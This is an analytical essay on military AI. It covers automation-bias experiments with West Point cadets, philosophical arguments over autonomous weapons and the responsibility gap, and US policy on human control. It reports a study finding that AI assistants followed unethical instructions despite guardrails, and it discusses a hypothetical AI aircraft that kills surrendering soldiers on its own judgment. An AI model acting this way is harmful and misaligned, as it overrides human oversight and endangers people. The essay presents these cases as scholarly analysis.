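Skill at the task mattered too. Participants who got every practice picture wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent of the time for those who got them all right. This makes sense, because people who are bad at recognising aircraft have more to gain from help.

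### Cadets against the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the test for a little course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The two groups matched in age and education, but the public sample came from nine countries and was 43 percent men, compared with 72 percent of the cadets.

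The researchers counted errors only for AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Recorded as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted to follow wrong advice, in wrong-advice trials only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

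The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice, and the difference is too large to put down to chance. The table gives this result twice, with different denominators. The first pair of figures, 3.9 percent for cadets and 9.0 percent for the public, are shares of all the trials counted, including those in which the advice was right. About half the trials had wrong advice, so the cadets made their 20 errors in roughly 258 opportunities, or about 8 percent. The second pair, 8.3 and 18.2 percent, come from a statistical model that used only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. These are the better guide for a commander who wants to know how often a crew will follow a machine's wrong advice.

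Kahn and colleagues also conclude that the two groups were equally averse to algorithms, because both rejected right advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure probably does not measure what it appears to. If half of the 516 trials had right advice, 229 rejections would mean that the cadets refused it almost nine times in ten. That is hard to believe, because the cadets got 77 percent of the practice pictures right and so would usually have given the right answer before the AI did.

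The likely explanation is that the count includes cadets who already agreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals suggest otherwise. If 236 cadets each completed five easy rounds and received AI advice in 44 percent of rounds, there were about 519 AI-advised trials, almost exactly the number they counted. The same calculation also matches the public's total. If so, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, learned that the AI agreed and kept the answer was counted as rejecting right advice.

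If so, the result may even hide a difference in the cadets' favour. Participants in both groups apparently changed their answer in about a tenth of the trials with right advice, but the cadets would have started with fewer wrong answers to correct. If first answers were as accurate as they had been during practice, the cadets would have corrected over two-fifths of their mistakes when the AI offered the right answer, and the public only about a fifth. This estimate is rough because practice had no time limit and the later rounds did. Still, the claim that West Point's training has no effect on algorithm aversion looks premature.

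The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still in testing, whereas the public barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of calibrated trust, and outside the laboratory a well-tested system should deserve more trust. In the experiment, though, the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, so the well-tested adviser was no more accurate and its testing record didn't help the cadets judge its advice.

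General trust in AI explains almost none of the gap. The cadets scored 0.61 on a scale of trust in AI and the public 0.59, and a person's score did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice. The groups did differ on one belief directly relevant to the task, that AI is more accurate than people. On balance, the public agreed and the cadets slightly disagreed.

### When rejecting advice is a mistake

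Whether someone should follow an adviser who disagrees with them depends on how accurate each of them is. When there are only two possible answers, a disagreement means that exactly one of them is right. Let *h* be the chance that the user is right and *a* the chance that the adviser is right. If their errors are independent, then once they disagree:

chance that the adviser is right = *a*(1 − *h*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

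The practice scores of the two groups give these results:

| User's accuracy | Adviser right 90% of the time | Adviser right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 77%, like the cadets | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 52%, like the public | 0.89 | 0.48 |

A typical cadet who disagrees with a 90 percent accurate adviser should therefore think the adviser is probably right, but with much less certainty than a typical member of the public should. Over 1,000 aircraft, the two would disagree about 284 times, with the adviser right in 207 cases and the cadet in 77. Unless the cadet can tell these cases apart, the best policy is to accept the adviser's answer every time. Schemmer and colleagues state the rule more generally, saying that people who cannot detect which answers are wrong should follow whoever is more accurate on average.

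A cadet who followed this policy would accept wrong advice 77 times, and a researcher who looked only at outcomes would record 77 cases of automation bias. When the adviser is right half the time, as in the experiment, the best policy is to refuse the advice whenever the two disagree. They would disagree 500 times, and the adviser would be right in only 115 of those cases. The researcher would record those 115 refusals as algorithm aversion, even though the cadet had made the best possible use of the adviser.

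But nobody told the participants how often the adviser was right. A cadet who read that an algorithm had been tested extensively might reasonably have guessed 90 percent. A cadet who believed that should have accepted the adviser's answer in most disagreements, but doing so would have lowered the cadet's score. In Guo and colleagues' terms, this cadet holds a false belief about the adviser's accuracy but reasons correctly from it. Telling the cadet the adviser's actual accuracy would therefore help, while training in critical thinking wouldn't help much.

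In the easier rounds, participants could check the aircraft against a guide. A disagreement with the advice was a reason to look again, and a cadet who clearly saw an enemy tail could ignore the odds. Accepting wrong advice in these rounds was a real lapse, and so was rejecting right advice after a careless second look. In the harder rounds, one feature was completely hidden, so participants often had only the odds to go on. Kahn and colleagues had good reason to leave these rounds out of their error counts, since nobody could fairly be blamed for a wrong answer. But the situation of a missile crew looking at a track on a screen may be closer to the harder rounds.

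The formula also treats both mistakes as equally bad, which a commander would not. Suppose that friendly and enemy aircraft are equally common, and that shooting down a friendly aircraft is four times as bad as letting an enemy through. An operator should then call an aircraft hostile only when the chance that it is hostile exceeds 80 percent. If a cadet identifies an aircraft as friendly and an adviser that is 90 percent accurate calls it hostile, the cadet should put that chance at 73 percent and hold fire. If the cadet calls it hostile and the adviser calls it friendly, the cadet should accept the advice. An experiment that gave both mistakes equal weight would count the first cadet as averse to algorithms whenever the adviser was right.

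### Skill, training and three years of AI

A large weakness of the comparison between cadets and the public is that the public was right only 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance with two possible answers. Many members of the public had evidently not learned the task or were not trying hard, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer. The cadets may have resisted wrong advice partly because they knew what the aircraft looked like.

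The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores. This helps, but five pictures are a crude measure of skill. A cadet who scored four out of five may have understood the method, while a survey respondent with the same score may have been lucky. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, one of the strong teams rejected too much good advice and one of the weak teams accepted too much bad advice. Across the teams, though, skill at the questions did not predict skill at using the AI. Being good at a task may therefore make people more likely to reject good advice without making them better at judging advice overall.

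The three years between the surveys are another problem. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so by 2025 the cadets had had years to see chatbots make confident mistakes, while most of the public sample had not. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising aircraft doesn't require knowledge of technology, that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little, and that the cadets' training is the more important difference. The first point is sound, but it applies to recognising the aircraft, not to judging the advice. The second is doubtful for university students under 25, who are among the people most likely to have started using chatbots. Testing a new group of civilian students would settle the matter cheaply.

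It is also unclear whether the cadets' knowledge of AI helped them. They averaged 0.41 on the index of AI background, against 0.25 for the public, and Kahn and colleagues argue that this puts them further along the curve towards good calibration. That depends on where the curve peaks, meaning the index score at which people changed their answers most. In the raw averages from 2022, the peak is at about 0.22, which would put the cadets well past it. But the coefficients of Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model place it at about 0.42, almost exactly the cadets' average. The two studies also weighted the index differently, so neither comparison is strong evidence. In the 2025 model, AI background had no significant effect on whether people followed wrong advice.

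Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, goes too far. The study compared people who had chosen West Point and been admitted with people who had not, so the difference between them may come from selection rather than training. In the same article, Horowitz said more cautiously that the results suggest such training could be effective. West Point could check whether it is by training half of a class before the test and the other half afterwards.

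Apart from its time limits, the experiment did not reproduce the stress of combat, and neither did Lushenko's surveys. A crew with no time to check the machine's advice might follow it or stick to its own first impression. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

The cadets probably did better than they would in service because their adviser was wrong so often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Anyone who checks a system that is wrong half the time will find plenty of reasons to distrust it, but no armed force would knowingly field such a system. A crew whose system is right 95 times in 100 might check carefully for a week, find almost no mistakes and stop checking. A more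 realistic test would use an adviser of that quality for whole shifts and count how many of its rare mistakes the crew still caught at the end.

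## Permissibility: whether a reliable machine may be given a lethal decision

A crew that knew exactly when to trust its drone would still face the question of whether the drone may choose whom to kill. Some ethicists object because they doubt that a machine could perform well enough in a real war, and better test results should reassure them. Others would object even if the machine never made a mistake. Most published arguments mix the two kinds of claim, so readers need to check separately whether a better machine would weaken each premise. These are individual authors' arguments, so they can't show how common each view is.

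### Arkin's case for autonomous weapons

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who helps to develop autonomous weapons, thinks they could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. The philosopher Robert Sparrow summarises his argument in *Robots and Respect* (2016). It has four steps:

1. Soldiers often break the laws of war.
2. Machines could break them less often. They can risk destruction while they make sure of a target, they may have better sensors, they combine information faster, and they feel no fear or anger.
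3. The standard a machine has to meet is how soldiers actually behave.
4. Armed forces may therefore use machines that behave better than soldiers.

Arkin would also give each weapon an "ethical governor", software that blocks any action the laws of war forbid.

Critics have mostly attacked the claim that machines could do better. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued that a robot could not understand people's intentions, so it could not tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter. Sparrow added that many people carry weapons without taking part in a war, and that a badly wounded soldier can look much like one lying in ambush. He thought a computer would need human-level general intelligence to judge such cases. These objections lose force as machines improve. CNAS's *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018) warned that progress would cause trouble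 for any ban based on what the technology could do at the time.

Sparrow had already conceded that robots might prove more reliable than people against some kinds of target in a limited area. There are few civilians in a submarine or air battle, and tanks look different from cars on radar.

Another problem with the ethical governor is that the armed force giving an unlawful order may also control the software that is supposed to block it. Arkin's robots might commit atrocities on command, even if they would not commit them out of anger. Rahwan (2025), in *AI assistants encourage dishonesty*, reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, in which AI followed unethical instructions more often than people did and built-in guardrails were inadequate. The experiments were about honesty, not war, but they count against assuming that a machine will refuse an order a soldier would obey.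 In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz argue that taking emotion out of killing may not make it more restrained, since colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide all involved systematic violence.

Sparrow also rejects Arkin's standard. Soldiers are able to refrain from killing civilians deliberately or negligently, so he thinks it reasonable to demand that they never do it. In his view, a force that negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse itself by pointing out that other forces kill three. Arkin could reply that in a campaign that kills 100 combatants, the better force would kill 20 civilians instead of 30, and that those ten lives matter even if the soldiers in the worse force could have behaved better. Testing can measure that difference, but it can't settle whether the right standard is 30 or zero.

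### The responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The AI knows that they want to surrender and has its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A person who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face it when a machine did it. He argues as follows:

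1. In a just war, it must be possible to hold someone fairly responsible for the deaths.
2. The designers are not responsible, because an autonomous machine makes choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the machine chose the target.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such machines.

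*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) traces the name for this problem, the "responsibility gap", to a 2004 paper by the philosopher Andreas Matthias.

Sparrow defends the requirement of responsibility partly as a matter of respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing our enemies, he writes, we treat them like vermin. He also argues that their families are entitled to know who killed them and why, and that courts cannot deter war crimes if they have nobody to prosecute. He accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons that would *typically* leave nobody to blame.

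Sparrow compares autonomous machines to child soldiers. Child soldiers make real decisions, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them, but the children are too young to bear full responsibility. Machines could be in the same position for a long time. To be punished, a machine would have to suffer in a way that people took seriously, and Sparrow argues that such a machine would be a moral person. Sending it to war would then defeat the purpose of sparing soldiers, since its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that future military robots could be blameworthy. Even if that is right, it offers little help to an army that wants robots in order to avoid deaths on its own side.

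Most replies defend the commander's responsibility. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter published by a US Defense Department institute, argues that a responsibility gap appears only when institutions leave one, deliberately or through negligence. He argues that an autonomous weapon has no more intentions than a rifle does, and that the intention behind a killing has always belonged to the person who authorised it. He gives the example of a ship's captain who is asleep when her crew negligently causes a collision. The US Navy still relieves her of command, because she answers for the ship.

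The captain's case shows that an institution can assign responsibility to someone who was not there. But losing a command is very different from being convicted of murdering prisoners, and Sparrow objects that it would be unfair to blame an officer for a killing the officer neither ordered nor could have prevented. The same difficulty arises if an officer volunteers in advance to answer for whatever the machine does, because offering to take the punishment for a stranger's crime does not make a person guilty of it.

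Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, instead spreads responsibility through the chain of command. This approach is more promising because an inquiry could examine what each person did wrong. One officer may have approved the weapon after poor tests, and another may have sent it somewhere it had never operated. The approach fails only if everyone took proper care and the machine committed an atrocity anyway.

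Better engineering would make that less likely. Filler holds that nobody may use a system unless they can reliably understand how it will behave where they mean to use it, and that a commander who does otherwise is culpable. If commanders kept to this rule, unexplained atrocities might become as rare as the accidents that Sparrow excuses. Predictability matters more here than accuracy. A drone that is right 99 times in 100 but goes wrong in ways nobody can foresee still leaves it unclear who is to blame, though less often.

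The argument also requires a machine that really chooses. In 2016 Sparrow suspected that his earlier paper had relied on an idea of autonomy too demanding for many weapons to meet, and he accepted that some weapons in development would simply carry out their commanders' intentions. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Michael Robillard rejects the idea of a machine that makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them. Child soldiers are a good answer to this, since they plainly do make decisions. But a target-recognition program alone does not make a weapon resemble a child, so Sparrow's argument applies less clearly to most weapons in use than to the one he imagined.

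### The accountability argument in 2026

Recent versions of the argument are more often about law. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) identifies two problems for a court. A machine can carry out an attack but cannot form a criminal intent, and the time between a commander's authorisation and the attack allows the commander to deny knowing what the machine would do. The paper argues that a state can still answer for authorising the weapon, but that convicting an individual is harder. The International Criminal Court's founding treaty covers commanders who "should have known" about a crime, but the paper finds that the leading precedent weighs against convicting them on that basis.

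The delay between an error and the death it causes can be much longer than a single mission. Responsible Statecraft cites Laurie Blank of Emory University, who uses "temporal accountability collapse" for cases where the mistake happened during a model's training, years before the strike. By then, it is hard to trace the death to the original error.

In these cases somebody may well have done something wrong, but a court cannot find or convict them. Sparrow's case is harder, because everyone may have behaved properly. Better records would help with the legal problem, and Filler points out that a machine can log the options it evaluated and rejected more fully than a soldier under fire can remember their own. But records would not help with Sparrow's problem, because even a perfect log cannot identify a culprit if nobody was to blame.

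Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, give a simpler version of the argument, that autonomous weapons cannot provide adequate accountability because it makes no sense to hold a weapon responsible. This is not enough on its own, since a rifle cannot be responsible either, yet armies hold riflemen to account. The argument works only with Sparrow's claim that no person can fairly be held responsible in the machine's place.

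### Whether people feel less responsible and get less blame

Sparrow's claim is about what would be fair, so experiments cannot refute it directly, but they can test two factual claims that often accompany it: that people who work with AI feel less responsible, and that others blame them less.

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Salatino and colleagues had cadets play drone operators who decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. The cadets worked without AI, with an AI that leaned towards attacking and with one that leaned towards restraint. In the morally difficult cases, the AI's input influenced their decisions. They also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI.

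Keeping the cadets in the loop to make the final decision did not keep their sense of responsibility intact. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* distinguishes four gaps, and this finding supports one of them, the "active responsibility gap", in which nobody is aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent the harm. The finding does not show that the cadets were less responsible, because a driver who follows a navigation system into a river may feel that the machine did it and still be at fault.

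Salatino and colleagues also used an implicit measure of agency, the sense of being the one who causes an event. Such measures often ask people to estimate the time between their action and its effect, which people tend to judge as shorter when they feel in control. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* found that these estimates grew longer as automation increased, which suggests a weaker sense of control. Among the cadets, though, implicit agency rose in the morally difficult cases. They may have felt more involved in those decisions even though they reported less responsibility for decisions made with AI.

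A human chain of command can weaken the sense of agency too. In *Only giving orders?*, both the people who acted under orders and the people who gave them had a weaker implicit sense of agency than people who chose freely. The cadet study compared AI support only with no AI support, so the drop in responsibility could come from having any adviser at all. A fair test would compare cadets who have an AI adviser with cadets who have a human one.

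Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments with a representative sample of the US public, varying how much control the human and the machine each had. When a mistake killed civilians, respondents blamed the drone operator less the more autonomous the machine was. Their trust in the machine's reliability hardly changed, so a different view of its accuracy does not seem to explain the shift in blame. They probably thought that a person with less control deserves less blame, which is the intuition behind Sparrow's argument.

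But respondents who excused the operator may have blamed someone else, such as the officer who sent the drone or the company that built it. The study reports on operators, while Sparrow's hardest case is the commander. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites research by Noh in which ordinary people spread responsibility across networks of humans and AI. If so, the public may still hold others responsible in cases where Sparrow thinks nobody is. An experiment could test this with Sparrow's own example by describing an atrocity in which nobody was negligent and letting respondents blame several people, one or none.

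### Dignity and respect

The philosopher Peter Asaro objects to machine killing even where responsibility is clear. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, separates the empirical question of whether a computer could make life-and-death decisions well enough from the moral question of whether it ought to make them at all. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Killing someone is legitimate only if a human being has made an informed and considered decision about it.
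2. A machine's output is not such a decision, however accurate it is.
3. Nobody may therefore give a machine the authority to start using lethal force.

Asaro supports the first premise with an analogy to courts. Due process gives people the right to question whether a rule fits their case and to appeal to human understanding. In his view, no level of performance would justify replacing the human officials who decide about people's rights. He also argues that a poorly trained person who approves targets from a list, with no time to think, may be "no better than an automaton". His principle would therefore rule out some systems that have a human in the loop.

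Asaro also argues that the laws of war presuppose human judgment. They do, but the people who wrote them had no other kind of decision-maker to consider, so this is weak evidence that they meant to exclude machines. The larger problem is that ordinary war already kills people whom nobody has considered individually. An artillery officer decides to shell a position without knowing who is in it. If that counts as a considered decision, a commander who studies an area and sends an autonomous drone into it may have made one too. Otherwise, much of modern warfare violates his principle.

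Sparrow took this difficulty seriously in 2016, starting from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person and aim an attack at someone, not just at a situation. With an autonomous weapon, nobody seems to decide that a particular person should die. But Sparrow admitted that the same is true of a landmine, and that an officer who launches a cruise missile rarely knows whom it will kill. If those weapons are compatible with respect for the enemy, an autonomous one could be too, provided it is only a tool.

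He therefore based his argument on what sending a robot to kill expresses. Mutilating a dead enemy causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for the person's humanity. What counts as contempt depends partly on shared convention. He wrote that most people already feel that sending a robot to kill would show deep disrespect for human life, and he thought this was enough to support a ban.

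In a response also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argue that the contrast with accepted weapons is an illusion. If a long-range missile does not insult its victims, it is hard to see why a robot would. Sparrow can answer that conventions are often inconsistent and still bind us, as with the treatment of corpses. But that makes his argument depend on public feeling. If people got used to autonomous weapons, as they have to missiles, using one might no longer express contempt. A long record of good performance could bring this about, so test results could eventually weaken his argument even though they have no direct bearing on it.

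Neither Asaro's principle nor Camosy's objection depends on what most people feel. In *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?*, Camosy (2026) writes that machine killing without human input goes against the principles of our civilisation.

The people at risk may see respect differently. Sparrow discusses the claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which did far more damage. He dismisses such a preference as coerced, because the civilians had done nothing to deserve either threat. He is right that it cannot justify attacking them. But if an attack will happen anyway, respecting them should include considering which method they would rather face. The example is only indirect evidence about autonomy, since people piloted those drones remotely.

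### Acting for moral reasons

In 2015, Purves, Jenkins and Bradley Strawser further objected that no set of rules can capture moral judgment, and that a machine cannot act for the right reasons even when it does the right thing. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* summarises both objections and then rejects them.

The claim that good judgment cannot be written down as rules is largely a claim about performance. If it is true, a machine that follows rules will sometimes make mistakes that a thoughtful person would not. This was a strong objection to designs like Arkin's governor. It is weaker against systems that learn from examples, because their designers do not have to write the rules down. Purves and colleagues could reply that such a system would still only imitate judgment. That may be true, but it is a different objection from the claim that the system will make mistakes.

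The objection that a machine cannot act for the right reasons would apply even if the machine never made a mistake. Suppose two soldiers shoot the same enemy fighters, all of them legitimate targets, one to protect a village and the other because he enjoys killing. Most people would think something was wrong with the second soldier's conduct, although the results were identical. A machine does not share the second soldier's enjoyment of killing, but it also lacks the first soldier's concern for the village.

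Those who see the machine as a tool will say that it needs no reasons of its own, since the commander has them. This argument works better for a missile aimed at a known bunker than for a drone that picks its own targets, because the commander's reasons explain why the drone is there but not why it attacked one person and spared another. Motives also may not affect whether a killing is permissible. A commander would have grounds to discharge a soldier who enjoys killing, but might not conclude that it was impermissible to kill the enemy fighters.

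Purves and colleagues treat a machine's lack of moral reasons as a *pro tanto* objection, meaning a serious one that other considerations can outweigh. A more accurate machine would still have no moral reasons, but Purves and colleagues could accept its use if it saved enough civilians. Asaro could not, because he rules out weighing the objection against lives saved.

### A duty to use the safer weapon

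If a machine would kill fewer civilians, refusing to use it would mean more civilian deaths. The laws of war require attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons to minimise harm to civilians. In a 2011 speech that Asaro quotes, Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, said it might be argued that this rule requires a commander to consider cyber operations, remote-controlled weapons or robots if they would achieve the same military advantage with less harm. But in the same speech he doubted whether anyone could program an autonomous weapon to obey the law reliably.

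Filler makes the moral case more firmly, arguing that a commander who knowingly chooses a slower or less discriminating human process over a more precise and tightly constrained AI accepts avoidable deaths for the sake of "moral safety". Filler applies this even where the human process is more predictable and the AI is less proven. But elsewhere in the chapter he writes that a simple and predictable system may be ethically preferable to an advanced one that nobody understands. The two passages are compatible only if tight constraints can make even a less proven AI predictable enough to use. A commander offered a promising new system would have to judge whether its constraints do this, and a mistake either way could lead to avoidable deaths.

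Asaro answers that the money should be spent on helping people make better decisions. If software can identify a target more reliably than a soldier, it can also advise the soldier, who then decides. The legal scholar Marta Bo likewise objects to comparisons that set humans against autonomous weapons. A soldier with a good AI adviser might avoid most of the civilian deaths that a fully autonomous weapon would avoid, without violating Asaro's principle. The calibration experiments suggest that this is harder than it sounds, because people often accept incorrect advice and reject correct advice.

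A human check also requires time and a working radio link. Sparrow has argued since 2007 that air combat may become too fast for human decisions, that enemies will jam the radio links to weapons, and that any country with fully autonomous weapons will pressure others to follow. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns against pilots enhancing their cognition to keep up with the drones they supervise. The case for a duty is therefore strongest where a human check is impossible, as with a salvo of incoming missiles. Asaro's principle is also hardest to accept there, because it would require a ship's crew to let missiles through whenever stopping them automatically might kill someone.

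### What a better score would change

Suppose engineers improve the drone from 95 to 99 correct identifications in 100. Over 200 identifications, the expected number of mistakes falls from ten to two. An operator or commander would have good reason to trust the drone more. The effect on an ethicist's view depends on which of these premises they hold.

| Premise | Who relies on it | Would a more reliable machine weaken it? |
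|---|---|---|
| Robots cannot recognise people's intentions | Human Rights Watch | Yes |
| Rules cannot capture moral judgment, so machines will make moral mistakes | Purves and colleagues | Yes, if the mistakes become rare |
| Commanders do not control what the machine does | Sparrow, 2007 | Partly, if its behaviour becomes more predictable |
| Someone must be fairly answerable for deaths in war | Sparrow, 2007 | No |
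| Nobody can punish a machine | Sparrow, 2007 | No |
| Sending a robot to kill expresses contempt | Sparrow, 2016 | Only if public feeling changes |
| Each use of lethal force needs a considered human decision | Asaro | No |
| A machine cannot act for moral reasons | Purves and colleagues | No, but saving enough lives could outweigh it |
| A machine only has to behave better than soldiers do | Arkin | No, since no test can support or refute it |

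An ethicist who hears the new reliability figure and does not change position may be consistent. So is a commander who responds to Asaro's argument by asking how many civilians would die if it were followed. Each needs information that the other has not provided. Arkin's supporters also rely on a moral premise, so they cannot claim that test results alone justify their position.

### Machines that give the orders

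These arguments are mostly about a machine that fires while people stand back. In 2023 Sparrow and Adam Henschke argued that future forces are more likely to use minotaur teams, in which an AI directs people, because AI is already good at mental work such as planning, while robots still struggle to move over rough ground. Lushenko later asked officers about teams of this kind.

A minotaur team seems to avoid the responsibility gap because a person pulls the trigger and can be tried in court, but that person may know only what the screen shows. Sparrow raised this problem in 2007 with a fighter pilot whose display marks each aircraft as friend or foe. If the display is wrong, the pilot still decided to fire, but did so relying on the machine's classification. Asaro's principle would rule out such a team unless the soldier had the time and information to question the order. *Conscientious Centaurs*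 considers the moral injury that soldiers may suffer when they are closely integrated with machines in a team. A soldier who killed the wrong person on a machine's instruction might feel guilty for the rest of his life, even though he had little chance to prevent it.

Experiments can partly show how far soldiers would question a machine's moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with an assistant, which was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for 21. The cadets then faced a dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers (about six million deaths) to sacrificing all the civilians (about four million). The assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians.

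Thirty of the 62 people changed their answers after this advice, including 20 of the 41 advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a human. The assistant then advised the opposite, and 28 of the 30 changed their answers again. About half of the 30 ended with their original answers.

The robot was about as persuasive as the person, which offers some reassurance to those who fear that soldiers will defer to machines in particular. That so many cadets shifted toward whatever advice came last is less reassuring. The study's design may explain some of this, because no group answered the question again without advice, and cadets may have taken each new message as a hint to reconsider. A hypothetical choice among millions of deaths is also far from a soldier's usual decisions. Still, any arrangement that relies on a soldier's conscience to stop a machine's bad order should allow for the possibility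 that the machine may influence that conscience.

### Soldiers who object and ethicists who do not

Some of the firmest objections to autonomous weapons come from people who have fought. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location, wounding two Rangers. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

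Arkin might use the same story to support his own side, since an experienced officer with good information still got it wrong. Ramos partly agrees. He writes that AI that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome, and he would welcome that help, but he objects to letting the machine decide. In a city at war, a child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he thinks telling these apart takes judgment that more data and computing power will not supply.

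His main reason, like Human Rights Watch's, is therefore about performance. He believes the limit is permanent, but if a machine came to read such a street better than a platoon leader, this part of his case would fail. Even a better machine would not replace the clear responsibility in his account of taking the blame, where his commander knew at once whose decision it had been. Operators evidently ask the ethicist's question too. In another Modern War Institute essay, the author recalls returning fire into palm and orange groves and asks whether relying on AI would make him more or less culpable for what he did.

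Several scholars defend autonomous weapons or reject the usual arguments against them. Kevin Jon Heller (2023), who writes on international law, argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Schulzke and Robillard reject the idea of a responsibility gap. Some scholars on each side have an interest in the outcome. Arkin helps to develop the weapons he defends, and Sparrow and Asaro helped to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which has called for discussion of a ban since 2009.

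Ramos and Sparrow both doubt that a machine can tell who is a threat on the street, so they would probably agree about its use there. They are more likely to disagree about the open ocean. Ramos writes that autonomous weapons may work there and at high altitude, because there is little to confuse them. Sparrow accepted in 2016 that a machine might be more reliable than a person in such places, but he still supported a ban because he thought sending a robot to kill sailors would disrespect their humanity, even if an officer had ordered the launch.

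## Human control: what policy texts require and what officers accept

An officer's decision to launch an autonomous weapon may not give anyone control over who dies. Campaigners and many ethicists demand "meaningful human control". US policy requires "appropriate" human judgment, and the British Ministry of Defence prefers "context-appropriate human involvement". The same weapon can meet one of these standards and fail another, even though they sound similar.

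### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013 but left its meaning open. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a more exact one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the place where it operates.
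- **Tracing:** its actions lead back to at least one person, among those who designed or used it, who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy an enemy radar, but the enemy has since moved the radar next to a clinic, and the commander would not want the drone to fire. The drone tracks the commander's reasons if it detects the clinic and holds fire, but not if it fires, even if it hits the radar precisely. Tracing depends on what people knew. If the commander sent the drone into a town knowing that it could not recognise a clinic, the attack traces back to the commander. If nobody involved understood this limitation, the attack traces back to no one, which is one way a responsibility gap can arise.

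Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot. A ship's automatic missile defence could meet both if it fires only at missiles over empty water and its crew know its faults. A person who approves every target may still provide neither kind of control. Authority alone is not enough for tracing. In the Patriot shootdown of the F-18, the tactical director had authority but misunderstood what the order would do.

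Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition is hard to turn into a rule. Tracking comes in degrees, and they do not fix how many reasons a weapon must respond to before the control is meaningful. A treaty inspector could not easily test for it either. Negotiators therefore tend to discuss limits they can write down and check, such as those on area, duration and types of target. The definition is also more permissive than Peter Asaro's principle that each use of lethal force needs a considered human decision, so ethicists do not all demand the same control.

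### Appropriate human judgment in US policy

The US standard is set by the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapons first issued in 2012. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to the Congressional Research Service, this means that humans must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which may then operate by itself. A 2018 US government paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

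Several of the directive's other requirements come close to the philosophers' two conditions. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions, or else stop or get an operator's input, which is a limited form of tracking. Training must teach operators and commanders what the system can and cannot do, and trained operators must find its controls easy to understand, which helps with tracing. If the system changes, for instance through machine learning, the Pentagon must retest it. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and three before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense may waive this review in cases of urgent military need. A recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

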